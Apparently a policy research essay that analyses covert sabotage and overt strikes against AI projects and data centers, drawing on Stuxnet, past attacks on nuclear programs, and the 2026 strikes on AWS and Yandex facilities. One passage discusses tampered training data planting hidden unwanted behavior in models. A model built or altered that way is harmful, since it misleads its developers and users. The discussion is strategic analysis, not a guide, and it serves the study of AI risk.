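A victim that loses nothing by continuing never gives up, however poor its chances look. Hidden distortion therefore works only alongside sanctions or some other burden, which agrees with Rovner and colleagues' view of sabotage as a supporting tool. Distortion is also less effective when the victim values success highly. If success in the example were worth ten times as much, the victim would give up at a true chance of 3 percent in a world without secret attacks, and at 5 percent after an attack that it thought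 20 percent likely. By Vićić and colleagues' formula, distortion would seldom change the outcome in such cases unless it was very strong, although they suggest it is particularly useful there because increasing the burden alone rarely works.

The historical evidence for the model is suggestive at most. Vićić and colleagues argue that Iran became more willing to negotiate in the years up to 2010, when its engineers could not explain their failures, and that this willingness led to the 2015 agreement limiting its nuclear program. Cato objects that Iran had already offered intrusive inspections in 2003, and sees no sign that broken centrifuges led Iran to accept a fuel swap in 2010.

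North Korea is the contrasting case. Its missile tests often failed, and there were unconfirmed reports of American cyberattacks. Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered a search for saboteurs, but he publicly honored his missile scientists, whereas Iran had fired engineers. North Korea's program continued. In the model, a victim that expects sabotage should behave this way. But experts disagree about whether the United States seriously attempted such attacks, and if it didn't, North Korea had no distortion to resist.

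### Sabotaging an AI project

Chips fail and software has bugs during any large training run, and the results are uncertain. A saboteur could hide some interference among these problems, just as Stuxnet's damage blended in with the breakdowns of an unreliable centrifuge model. A developer that became suspicious might lose more time halting runs, rechecking data and vetting staff than it lost to the interference.

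But an AI developer can check its results in ways that Iran could not. It can repeat part of a run on other machines, or compare a large run's results with predictions from smaller ones. It also sees what competitors achieve with similar methods, so a few failures give it less reason to think the goal is out of reach. And a government that regards AI as decisive for its security will value success very highly and probably expect foreign interference. Distortion has the least effect under these conditions. MAIM would strengthen the expectation of interference, since it calls for rival powers to discuss sabotage openly.

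A private company may be easier to discourage. Vićić and colleagues note that the cost in their model need not come from sanctions, as long as the victim can avoid it by stopping. Training runs are expensive enough to count as such a cost. Investors who see several disappointing models might withdraw their money even if the researchers still believe in the project.

The saboteur would also have to keep its access, because friction builds up slowly and developers change their equipment and software between runs. But each act of interference could expose the agents or programs the saboteur also used to watch the project. Rovner and colleagues point out that spies tend to dislike sabotage for this reason. A state that feared a rival's AI could lose its view of the project just when it most needed to know how far the work had come.

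If the victim discovered the sabotage, the next attempt would be harder. Arquilla says advanced cyber tools are to some extent "wasting assets", because victims repair the weaknesses and improve their security in general. An attack that delayed one model by a few weeks could therefore leave its more capable successors better protected, so a state might want to save its best access for a project it feared more.

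Even an undetected saboteur may not know whether it succeeded. The United States could follow Stuxnet's effects through intercepted communications, and inspectors' cameras at Natanz recorded centrifuges leaving the plant. The IAEA also published production figures every quarter, yet experts still disagree about how much delay the attack caused. No comparable body publishes figures on training runs. The quality of the resulting model may not settle the question either, since a disappointing model might have failed anyway and a good one might have been better without the attack. If a government overestimates the delay, it will waste time it needs, and if it underestimates the delay, it may launch missile strikes unnecessarily.

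### A model that runs but is less safe

Unlike a broken centrifuge, which stops enriching uranium, a damaged AI model may keep working, and its makers may release it without knowing about the damage. This danger could arise from interference that changes what the model learns, but not directly from interference that only slows or halts a training run.

Developers test their models' abilities constantly and would probably notice a large loss, but they could more easily miss a change in how a model behaves in rare situations. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that tampered training data can produce hidden unwanted behavior in small models even when the data seem to have little effect by themselves. This is limited evidence about the largest models, but a saboteur could not assume that its interference would only make a model weaker.

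Sabotage could defeat its own purpose for a state that fears loss of control if it left the rival with a model that was nearly as capable but less predictable. A state that fears domination might welcome a less reliable model in the rival's hands, but it would have less reason to if the rival's armed forces relied on that model, because unpredictable behavior in a crisis would endanger both sides.

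Sabotage could also make a model less safe without altering it. The operators at Natanz stopped trusting their instruments. A developer in the same position could not rely on its safety tests, and if it had lost months to unexplained faults, it might test less to make up the time. If it suspected its staff, it might also dismiss people who understood the model's weaknesses.

The harm could also spread beyond the rival's country. Stuxnet's makers designed it for one plant, but it infected more than 100,000 computers. A flawed AI model could likewise reach customers anywhere, including in the country that sabotaged it. A saboteur that realized what it had done could warn the developer, but the warning would expose the operation, and the developer might mistake it for another attempt to slow the project.

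## What overt attack does to data centers

An overt attack leaves visible damage, whereas a saboteur may never find out whether an operation worked. Two series of strikes in 2026 offer some evidence of how long data centers take to recover. In March, Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Persian Gulf, and in October, Ukraine attacked those of Russia's largest technology companies. Both attackers were already at war, and neither stopped a frontier AI project. The strikes are therefore better evidence about damage and repair than about how a leading AI power would respond to an attack in peacetime.

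### Why data centers are exposed

Data centers are large, they cannot move, and their systems depend on one another, Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. An average data center covers about 100,000 square feet (9,300 square meters), and those for frontier AI can be much larger. Most stand above ground, where they are hard to hide. Owners can build only where there is plenty of electricity, cooling and fast network connections.

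Mint's *Decoded* (2026) explains that damage to power or cooling equipment can close a facility even if its servers are intact. An attack can therefore stop a training run without destroying any chips. The owner must then repair the site or move the chips elsewhere, and either may be quicker than replacing the chips.

Cloud companies keep spare capacity at other sites in case one fails, but an attacker can disable several at once. According to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), the Russian technology company Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers, but Ukraine hit three of them in four days.

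### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes AWS as reporting structural damage and disrupted power. In some places, water from firefighting caused further damage.

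Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility, so these were overt attacks. It said the data centers supported enemy intelligence activities, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* (2026). Iran's stated reason concerned the war, not the danger of any AI model. The sites provided general cloud services, and the outages affected some banks.

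AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers that can take over from one another. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working to restore the other two UAE zones but gave no date, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

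After the March strike, AWS began advising customers in Bahrain to move, and most did so before the region failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Others restarted elsewhere from backups.

Six months is a long time for a company as rich as Amazon to leave data centers out of service, but it was trying to repair them in a region still under threat of attack and probably had less reason to hurry once its customers were running elsewhere. A government that saw an AI project as vital to its security would presumably try to rebuild faster.

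### Effects on the Gulf's AI plans

*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says officials are now likely to spread the country's largest AI project across the UAE, according to sources. The original design put the whole 5-gigawatt campus on one site of 10 square miles (26 square kilometers). Officials are also considering air defenses and underground construction. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going as planned. The campus's first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, will have a capacity of one gigawatt, and the first 200 megawatts are due to start operating in 2026.

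Dispersing the campus would limit the damage from any one strike, but it could make the campus less useful for training, since chips at scattered sites are hard to use together. It would affect answering users' questions much less, because each site can handle some of the requests.

Elsewhere in the Gulf, construction on AI projects worth more than $100 billion has generally continued, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Insurance costs have risen sharply, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has delayed some supplies. Oracle, an American cloud company, opened more data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia after the attacks. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), one of its executives said that the company was reluctant to reveal all their locations, and that customers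 were postponing routine purchases but going ahead with important ones.

The attacks did not deter the US government either. *A chip deadline and a war* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that in July the government let G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced American chips without an export license until April 2027. It is less clear whether the attacks deterred OpenAI. The company was expected to take a fifth of the campus, but *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that it had signed no lease by September. OpenAI had announced its plans in May 2025, nine months before the war, so the attacks cannot fully explain why it had not signed.

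Investors may still change their minds. In October, the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened governments and companies in the region that help AI firms he considers complicit in attacks on Iran. Such threats could deter some construction without another strike, but so far demand for computing power has mostly outweighed the danger.

### Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers

Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers first. From September 23, its strikes damaged or destroyed facilities belonging to at least eight companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reports that Russia's defense ministry said the Ukrainian military used such sites for communications and processing intelligence.

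Ukraine's own strikes began on the night of October 7. The main targets belonged to Russia's two leading AI developers, Yandex and Sberbank, and to the social network VKontakte. Yandex also runs Russia's leading search engine, and Sberbank is the country's largest bank.

| Date in October | Site and owner | AI supercomputers there | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo, Yandex | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov | Large fire; the whole site shut down |
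| 9 | Kaluga, Yandex | None | Several modules out of operation |
| 11 | Vladimir, Yandex | Galushkin | Hits on five of nine buildings; the whole site shut down |
| 14 | Balakovo, Sberbank | One planned for 2027 | Extent unknown |
| 18 | St. Petersburg, data center serving VKontakte | None reported | Extent unknown |

Ukraine's military did not immediately confirm the Sasovo strike. The next day, the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point announced that the country's forces had used its drones against Kaluga, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fire Point* (2026).

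Ukraine says it was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. A Reuters report carried by KSL, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, suggested another motive, describing the series of attacks as "appearing to target Moscow's ambitions" in AI. This is an inference from the choice of sites, and the best evidence for it is the Balakovo site, which was still under construction. An attack there could interrupt few services but could delay what Russian state media had described as the country's future largest supercomputer.

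Other targets fit the inference less well. The Kaluga site housed none of Yandex's supercomputers. Ukraine also hit the VKontakte site, and it had been attacking oil refineries and retailers' warehouses since before October. Even at Sasovo, Ukraine may not have been aiming at the data center, which stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the defense industry. The Kyiv Independent could not establish which of the two Ukraine meant to hit (*Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*). Retaliation explains the timing well. A wish to slow Russian AI may have influenced which sites Ukraine chose, but no Ukrainian statement confirms this.

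The attacks did not deter Russia, which struck a data center in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on December 2, CNews reports. But the war had already lasted more than four years and each side had many reasons to keep attacking, so this exchange is weak evidence of how a state would respond to a first strike on its AI industry.

### What happened to the supercomputers

Yandex had trained its language models, including YandexGPT, on its three supercomputers. In early coverage, Tom's Hardware thought they were unlikely to have survived because the Sasovo fire was so large, and Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin* reported that the Vladimir strike had destroyed Galushkin.

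On October 26, Yandex said that the strikes had damaged none of the three supercomputers. It said it had moved them and was setting them up at new sites, where they would go on training models, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» сообщил о сохранности суперкомпьютеров после атак ВСУ* (2026). Satellite images show only the outside of the buildings, so they do not contradict this account, though the company has an obvious interest in playing down its losses.

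If Yandex is right, the machines at Sasovo were out of use for at least two and a half weeks, since they were still not running when it made the statement, but this was a much smaller setback than their destruction would have been. Attackers and outside experts could see burning buildings within hours, but for more than two weeks they did not know whether the chips inside had survived. As with sabotage, though to a lesser degree, an overt attacker may misjudge how much time it has gained.

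The supercomputers were also small by the standards of leading AI companies. Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026) gives 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips for Chervonenkis and 1,096 for Lyapunov, from Yandex's specifications. Galushkin had 1,088, according to Centrum.cz. The A100, a 2020 model, trains AI about a third as fast as an H100, so the 3,776 chips together equal roughly 1,200 H100s. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they would take between six and seven years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, and about eight months to complete one a tenth that size.

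Yandex had publicly described these machines and their sites, but it has since opened a new data center without disclosing its location. The machines have far less computing power than the roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues consider detectable, so Ukraine may find them much harder to locate now that they have moved. A first attack could therefore make later ones less effective, at least against small projects.

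### Moving the work and rebuilding the sites

Yandex got its services running again long before it could rebuild. By late October, it had restored the key functions of every service, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» потерял в прибыли из-за увлечений ИИ и музыкой* (2026). It used reserve sites it had prepared in advance and others the government helped it find. It said it did not need to increase capital spending because it had already bought spare equipment, but it withdrew its financial forecasts for the year.

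Most of the data survived too. Yandex's cloud business had restored access to about 90 percent of customers' data by October 23 and just over 97 percent by November 10. The remaining 2.84 percent is permanently lost. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*, the company blames critical equipment damage and a lack of backups, and says that customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. AWS also lost only data stored in a single place, and model weights would likewise be lost only if there were no copies elsewhere.

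The buildings will take longer. *Kommersant*, a Russian business newspaper, estimated that Yandex had lost about 115 megawatts of capacity, as *Атаки дронов на дата-центры России усугубили дефицит мощностей* (2026) relates. That is little more than a tenth of the first phase of the UAE campus, but Russia was already short of 150 to 200 megawatts. The newspaper's estimates of replacement times were:

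- Two to six months for power, cooling and other engineering equipment.
- About a year and a half for a new building.
- Up to two years for a supercomputer, because of sanctions.

These forecasts date from the weeks after the strikes, and further attacks could make them too optimistic. The last figure would apply only if Russia had lost a supercomputer.

The shortage of data center space and power could slow AI work even if every chip is intact, because other users compete for both. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) reports that customers already occupy nearly 90 percent of Russia's cloud capacity. Some companies are looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus. President Vladimir Putin has also ordered private data centers to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for Russian information services, and the government can claim that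 capacity at a day's notice. The decree could help keep essential services running after another attack, but it might also leave less computing power for AI.

### Why Russia would struggle to replace the chips

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The rules cover the A100, the H100, and complete systems that contain them. Russian companies can still get some chips through intermediaries, but they pay more and must find a seller willing to risk breaking sanctions. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in September that the difficulty of buying modern chips was the main reason Russia lagged behind the United States and China in AI.

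Chinese chips are an alternative, and Sberbank is negotiating to buy some. But its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, considers Nvidia's dominance in software an even greater problem than access to chips. AI developers generally write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so a Russian developer that lost its Nvidia chips would need time to adapt its programs even after Chinese replacements arrived.

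Sanctions and physical attack thus reinforce each other. Russia is closer to the case in the earlier worked example where growth restarts from whatever survives the attack, while a country that can buy chips freely is closer to the case where planned supply continues. The United States and China would be harder to cut off, because American companies can order new chips from Nvidia and China makes some of its own.

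### How far behind Russia already was

Estimates of Russia's lag in AI differ widely. Reuters reports that Sberbank puts its own models and Yandex's up to nine months behind the leaders. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate of as much as three to five years.

The longer estimate fits better with Yandex's old and fairly small supercomputers, and a university close to the Kremlin has little reason to exaggerate Russia's weakness. Sberbank sells AI and benefits from seeming close to the leaders. But the two estimates may measure different things, because a company can use published methods or adapt openly available models to offer a product much closer to the frontier than one it could have trained by itself.

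Both estimates had Russia behind before the first strike. Martin expects the attacks to have minimal effect on the global AI race, though he thinks they will set Russia back further because it cannot easily replace its A100s. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, went further and told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". Both assessments probably overstate the damage, because they were made before Yandex announced that its supercomputers had survived.

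Balakovo could turn out to matter more. Sberbank has spent years building the site, which Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) values at 30 billion rubles (about $360 million). The bank said after the attack that all its services were running normally, but an unfinished site would have had few services to lose. Some Russian commentators still concluded that Sberbank protected its data centers better than Yandex did. A better test is whether the supercomputer starts work in 2027 as planned, although a delay would be hard to attribute to the drones alone, because Sberbank was already struggling to buy chips.

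## Weapons programs that were sabotaged, bombed or left alone

The strikes on data centers in the Gulf and Russia were part of wider wars and are too recent for anyone to know their long-term effects. Attacks on nuclear programs provide older evidence, and they were usually meant mainly to stop a dangerous technology. Singh (2021), in *The Limits of Military Coercion in Halting Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Programme*, counts 29 states that have pursued nuclear weapons, of which only Iran, Iraq and Syria had suffered military attacks on their programs by then. Ten of the 29 built weapons. Singh attributes most of the others' restraint to causes other than force, such as sanctions, security guarantees from an ally, or the fall of the faction that wanted the bomb.

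The count leaves out the Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear project during the Second World War, as well as attacks that a government planned and then dropped, as the United States did with China in 1964. Both belong in a comparison, because a list of completed attacks omits the cases where a government decided it was better to wait.

### Vemork, 1943 to 1944

The Vemork plant in German-occupied Norway was Europe's only large source of heavy water. As Arquilla explains, heavy water slows neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction in uranium. The Allies were working on an atomic bomb and feared that Germany would use Vemork's output to build one first.

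The Allies knew the plant well because Norwegian scientists who had worked with it escaped to Britain and supplied drawings. They knew much less about the German bomb project. Early in 1942, the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and research continued on a small scale, but the Allies kept planning as if Germany were still racing to build one.

The Norwegian scientists argued against bombing, the obvious overt option, because the heavy water equipment stood in the basement of a strong concrete building and bombs could kill many people in the valley. Britain therefore tried sabotage. In the first attempt, in November 1942, two gliders carrying 34 men crashed in Norway before reaching the plant, and the Germans executed the survivors. The Germans also learned the target from the failed raid and strengthened its defenses.

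On the night of February 27, 1943, nine Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got into the plant, blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water and destroyed about 500 kg of it. Nobody was hurt. The commandos needed secrecy to get in, but they wore British uniforms and left a British submachine gun behind so that the Germans would blame Britain and not take revenge on local people.

The Germans had the plant working again within a few months. Better security made another sabotage raid very difficult, so in November 1943 the Americans sent more than 140 heavy bombers, which dropped over 700 bombs. Most missed, and the cells in the basement survived. The bombing killed about 20 Norwegian civilians, and the Norwegian government in exile protested that nobody had consulted it.

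Even so, the bombing persuaded the Germans that the Allies would keep coming back, which the much more accurate sabotage had not done. They decided to stop production and move the remaining heavy water to Germany. On February 20, 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across Lake Tinn. Eighteen people died, 14 of them Norwegian.

The three attacks probably slowed German reactor research. In the spring of 1945, physicists in southern Germany came fairly close to a chain reaction but lacked the heavy water and uranium for a large enough reactor. Even with a working reactor, Germany would still have been years from a bomb, so the attacks removed a much smaller danger than the Allies believed.

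### Iraq, 1979 to 1981

In the 1970s, Iraq bought a research reactor, usually known as Osirak, from France. Israel feared that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for a bomb, and first asked France to cancel the sale, without success.

In April 1979, explosives damaged the core components of Iraq's reactor in a warehouse at the French port of La Seyne-sur-Mer, shortly before they were due to be shipped. An unknown environmental group claimed responsibility, but historians attribute the operation to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Repairs delayed the shipment by about six months. In June 1980, an Egyptian physicist who worked for the Iraqi program was killed in his Paris hotel room. Iran, by then at war with Iraq, bombed the reactor site that September but did little damage.

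Construction of the reactor continued, and Israel's government faced a deadline. Once the reactor was running, an air strike could spread radioactive material over Baghdad's outskirts. The heads of Mossad and military intelligence both opposed a strike, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin overruled them. On June 7, 1981, eight F-16 fighter-bombers destroyed the reactor. Israel announced the attack the next day, and the UN Security Council condemned it. Iraq did not retaliate directly because its army was fighting Iran.

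For many years, people cited the raid as proof that preventive force works. Singh quotes the journalist Nicholas Kristof, who wrote in 2002 that without it Iraq would have had nuclear weapons in the 1980s. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi side, disagrees. By Singh's account of her work, the reactor was poorly suited to a weapons program. Experts doubted that it could make enough plutonium, and IAEA inspectors would have detected an attempt to divert the plutonium. The bombing strengthened the Iraqis who wanted nuclear weapons and drew a distracted Saddam's attention to the program.

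Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, later said the program grew from 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000 after the raid. Others have questioned Hamza's reliability, but Singh thinks Iraq was clearly much closer to a bomb in 1991 than in 1981.

Arquilla views the raid more favorably. He thinks it set Iraq back, and that the secret program moved too slowly to give Saddam a nuclear deterrent before an American-led coalition drove his army out of Kuwait in 1991. Singh reports that some of the raid's defenders estimate it set Iraq back about four years, but concede that it also gave Arab states more reason to seek the bomb. Eisenstadt (2025), in *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program*, estimates that replacing such a reactor or developing enrichment instead could take at least five to seven years.

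These accounts can mostly be reconciled. The raid closed one route to a bomb and pushed Iraq to work much harder on another, which was slower and more difficult to detect. We can only guess what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. The program finally stopped because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, which nobody in Israel could have counted on in 1981.

The 1991 war also revealed how well Iraq had hidden its work. When the bombing began, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. UN inspectors later found more than 20, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the US Air Force. As Eisenstadt recounts, much of the equipment survived the air campaign, and the scientists kept their knowledge. The inspectors found and destroyed what was left. They could do so only because Iraq had lost the war and accepted inspections as a condition of the ceasefire.

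### Syria, 2007

In the spring of 2007, Israel gave the United States photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. They showed a nearly finished reactor similar to one North Korea used to make plutonium. Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it.

Bush writes in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that his advisers considered an American air strike, a secret ground raid, and publicly exposing the reactor so that other governments could press Syria to dismantle it. The CIA and the military thought it too risky to get a team in and out with enough explosives. Bombing was feasible, but American intelligence had found no plant for separating plutonium from the reactor's fuel. The CIA was confident that the building was a reactor but, as Singh notes, had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program.

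Four years earlier, Bush had invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. He told Olmert that he could not justify bombing another country unless his intelligence agencies said the site was part of a weapons program, and he proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Olmert thought publicity would give Syria time to finish the reactor. Once it was running, bombing it could contaminate the Euphrates, which flows past the site.

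Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on September 6, 2007, and Israel said nothing about it. Syria complained that Israeli planes had entered its airspace and dropped munitions on empty land, then cleared the ruins and put up another building there. Both governments knew who had carried out the attack and what it had hit, but for different reasons neither wanted to discuss it. Syria would have had to admit that the building was a secret reactor.

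The United States published its evidence the following April, and Syria still did not retaliate. By then nearly eight months had passed, and a war over a building whose purpose Syria denied would have been hard to justify. Israel did not acknowledge the strike until 2018.

Syria never rebuilt after Israel's attack, which Singh considers the only military attack to have ended a nuclear weapons program. Singh gives three reasons. The program was at an early stage, with few sites to find. It was secret, so President Bashar al-Assad faced no public demand to restart it. Israel also kept silent about the attack, which spared him pressure to respond. Singh adds that a state at this stage often lacks the skills to build a bomb and is more willing to accept its losses.

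Syria's civil war may be a fourth reason it did not try again, and may matter just as much as the others. Eisenstadt points out that the war broke out in 2011, less than four years after the strike and before Syria could have replaced the reactor. Rebels overthrew Assad in 2024. Israel's silence probably made a quick retaliation less likely, but it is hard to credit it with keeping Syria from trying again while its government was fighting for survival.

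### Iran since 2020: sabotage and killings

Iran had a far larger program than Iraq or Syria and had spread it over more sites. After Stuxnet, Israel kept up deniable attacks on the program. In 2020, explosions hit the Natanz enrichment plant and a missile production base. That November, a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, outside Tehran. In April 2021, an explosion cut the power at Natanz, a week after the United States began efforts in Vienna to restore the 2015 nuclear agreement. Singh reports that some observers saw the explosion as a warning to Washington not to rejoin the agreement without getting more from Iran.

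Dolzikova and Savill (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explain that these methods were attractive because they let Israel repeatedly set back Iran's nuclear program with some deniability, and let both countries stay within the unwritten rules of their shadow war. But Iran rebuilt the damaged sites, moved work into better protected ones and increased its nuclear activity.

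The attack that blacked out Natanz reduced Iran's enrichment output for a time but was followed by a step that brought the country closer to a bomb. Intelligence officials told *The New York Times* that Iran might need at least nine months to restore production there. Within days, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, far above its previous maximum of 20 percent and close to the 90 percent typical of weapons. It could do this with a small number of undamaged centrifuges.

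Killing Fakhrizadeh had a similar result. Days after his death, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered more enrichment and restricted inspections. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that since February 2021 inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. As a result, the agency can no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran has.

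### Iran in 2025 and 2026: open war

An overt attack on Iran's nuclear program had become more attractive by 2025, because Iran had more highly enriched uranium and its retaliation was feared less. The IAEA estimated that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent had reached 440.9 kg. Eisenstadt noted in March 2025 that Israel had destroyed most of the missiles that Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally, had kept ready for such a war, and that an air raid in October 2024 had knocked out important Iranian air defenses.

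Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22. Both governments admitted the attacks. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that the strikes disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges. The IAEA counted seven affected facilities that were declared and held nuclear material, including Iran's main enrichment plants.

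Estimates of the delay varied as much as they had for Stuxnet. An early American intelligence assessment put it at a few months, and the White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong", according to MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran’s nuclear program was only set back* (2025). Later estimates by US agencies imply a somewhat longer delay of three to nine months. Before the strikes, the agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards they thought it would take about nine months to a year, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*.

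This figure is how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to, not how long the strikes delayed one. American agencies gave the same estimate in May 2026, almost a year after the strikes, which suggests that Iran had recovered little. The delay was therefore already longer than nine months, unless Iran was making progress that the agencies could not see. Ephraim Asculai, a former official of Israel's atomic energy commission, told Arutz Sheva in *The threat from Isfahan* that the damage may delay a bomb by only two or three more years, because Iran still has its staff, its knowledge and most of its equipment.

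On February 28, 2026, two days after a round of American-Iranian talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. They mostly targeted conventional forces and Iran's leaders. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water production plant. A structure about 350 meters from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station, was also damaged. After two months of war, the American estimate had not changed, partly because few large nuclear targets remained that bombers could destroy easily and safely.

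The attacks have not brought a settlement so far either. ABC News' *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026) describes an interim deal reached in June, but the United States resumed large strikes on July 8, accusing Iran of breaking the deal's terms on the Strait of Hormuz. It later turned to economic pressure, according to TASS's *US waiting for Iran’s next move on ending war*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that in July American intelligence agencies judged the strikes unlikely to soften Iran's position. On December 4, the strait was still closed, and President Donald Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

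### What is left of Iran's program

The main uncertainty is the uranium Iran had already enriched. Its 60 percent stock would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, by the IAEA's estimate. The agency believes about half of the stock was in tunnels at Isfahan but has not been able to check since the war of June 2025. The Straits Times notes that an attacker might have to destroy or remove this stock to set the program back much further.

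An enrichment plant may also have survived. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new one at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. In its report of November 13, 2026, the IAEA said it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (CNA, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). Diplomats think it is somewhere in the tunnel network. Eisenstadt estimated before the war that a small secret plant might need only a few hundred advanced centrifuges, and that Iran could rebuild a significant capability within a year or two if it hurried.

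The inspectors who could settle these questions have largely lost their access. After the first war, Iran passed a law that lets its Supreme National Security Council withhold cooperation until certain security conditions are met, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* An agreement to resume inspections lasted from September to November 2025. Since then, inspectors have visited only Bushehr. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

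Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argues that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, and that Iran built underground sites because the United States and Israel had threatened it, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). This argument is convenient for a government that was hiding nuclear work long before 2025, but the attacks did end most of the remaining monitoring. The United States and Israel now face a smaller program but know less about it. The IAEA has not reported that Iran is building a bomb, but it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material.

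### China, 1963 to 1964

In the early 1960s, American intelligence agencies knew that China was working on a nuclear bomb, and President John F. Kennedy considered the prospect extremely dangerous. He feared that Mao Zedong, who had spoken lightly of nuclear war, would be harder to deter than the Soviet leadership. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified papers to reconstruct the debate over whether to stop China's program.

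The US government considered a range of options short of war for stopping China's nuclear program. In July 1963, Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the program or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. That September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, came to Washington with proposals for commando raids on the mainland. Kennedy asked whether planes could drop 300 to 500 men at a suspected nuclear site without being shot down. The military also prepared plans for conventional bombing.

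In an April 1964 paper, the State Department planner Robert Johnson weighed an American air attack, an air attack by Taiwan, sabotage by agents already in China, and an airdropped team of saboteurs from Taiwan. Johnson thought that even a successful attack would put China's known nuclear plants out of operation for perhaps four to five years at most. China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia, and other countries would condemn an unprovoked attack.

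Johnson also questioned how much harm a Chinese bomb would do. The United States would remain vastly stronger, and China would know that using a nuclear weapon could lead to its own destruction. A small arsenal would give China prestige and might make its neighbors nervous, but it would not justify an attack that would do great political damage or carry high military risks.

On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided to let China carry out its nuclear test rather than launch an unprovoked attack. They kept the option of attacking in case war broke out with China for some other reason, and agreed to sound out the Soviet Union once more. When the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject, the Soviet ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. Two weeks after the decision, Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that China might soon test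 a weapon, which made the test less of a shock.

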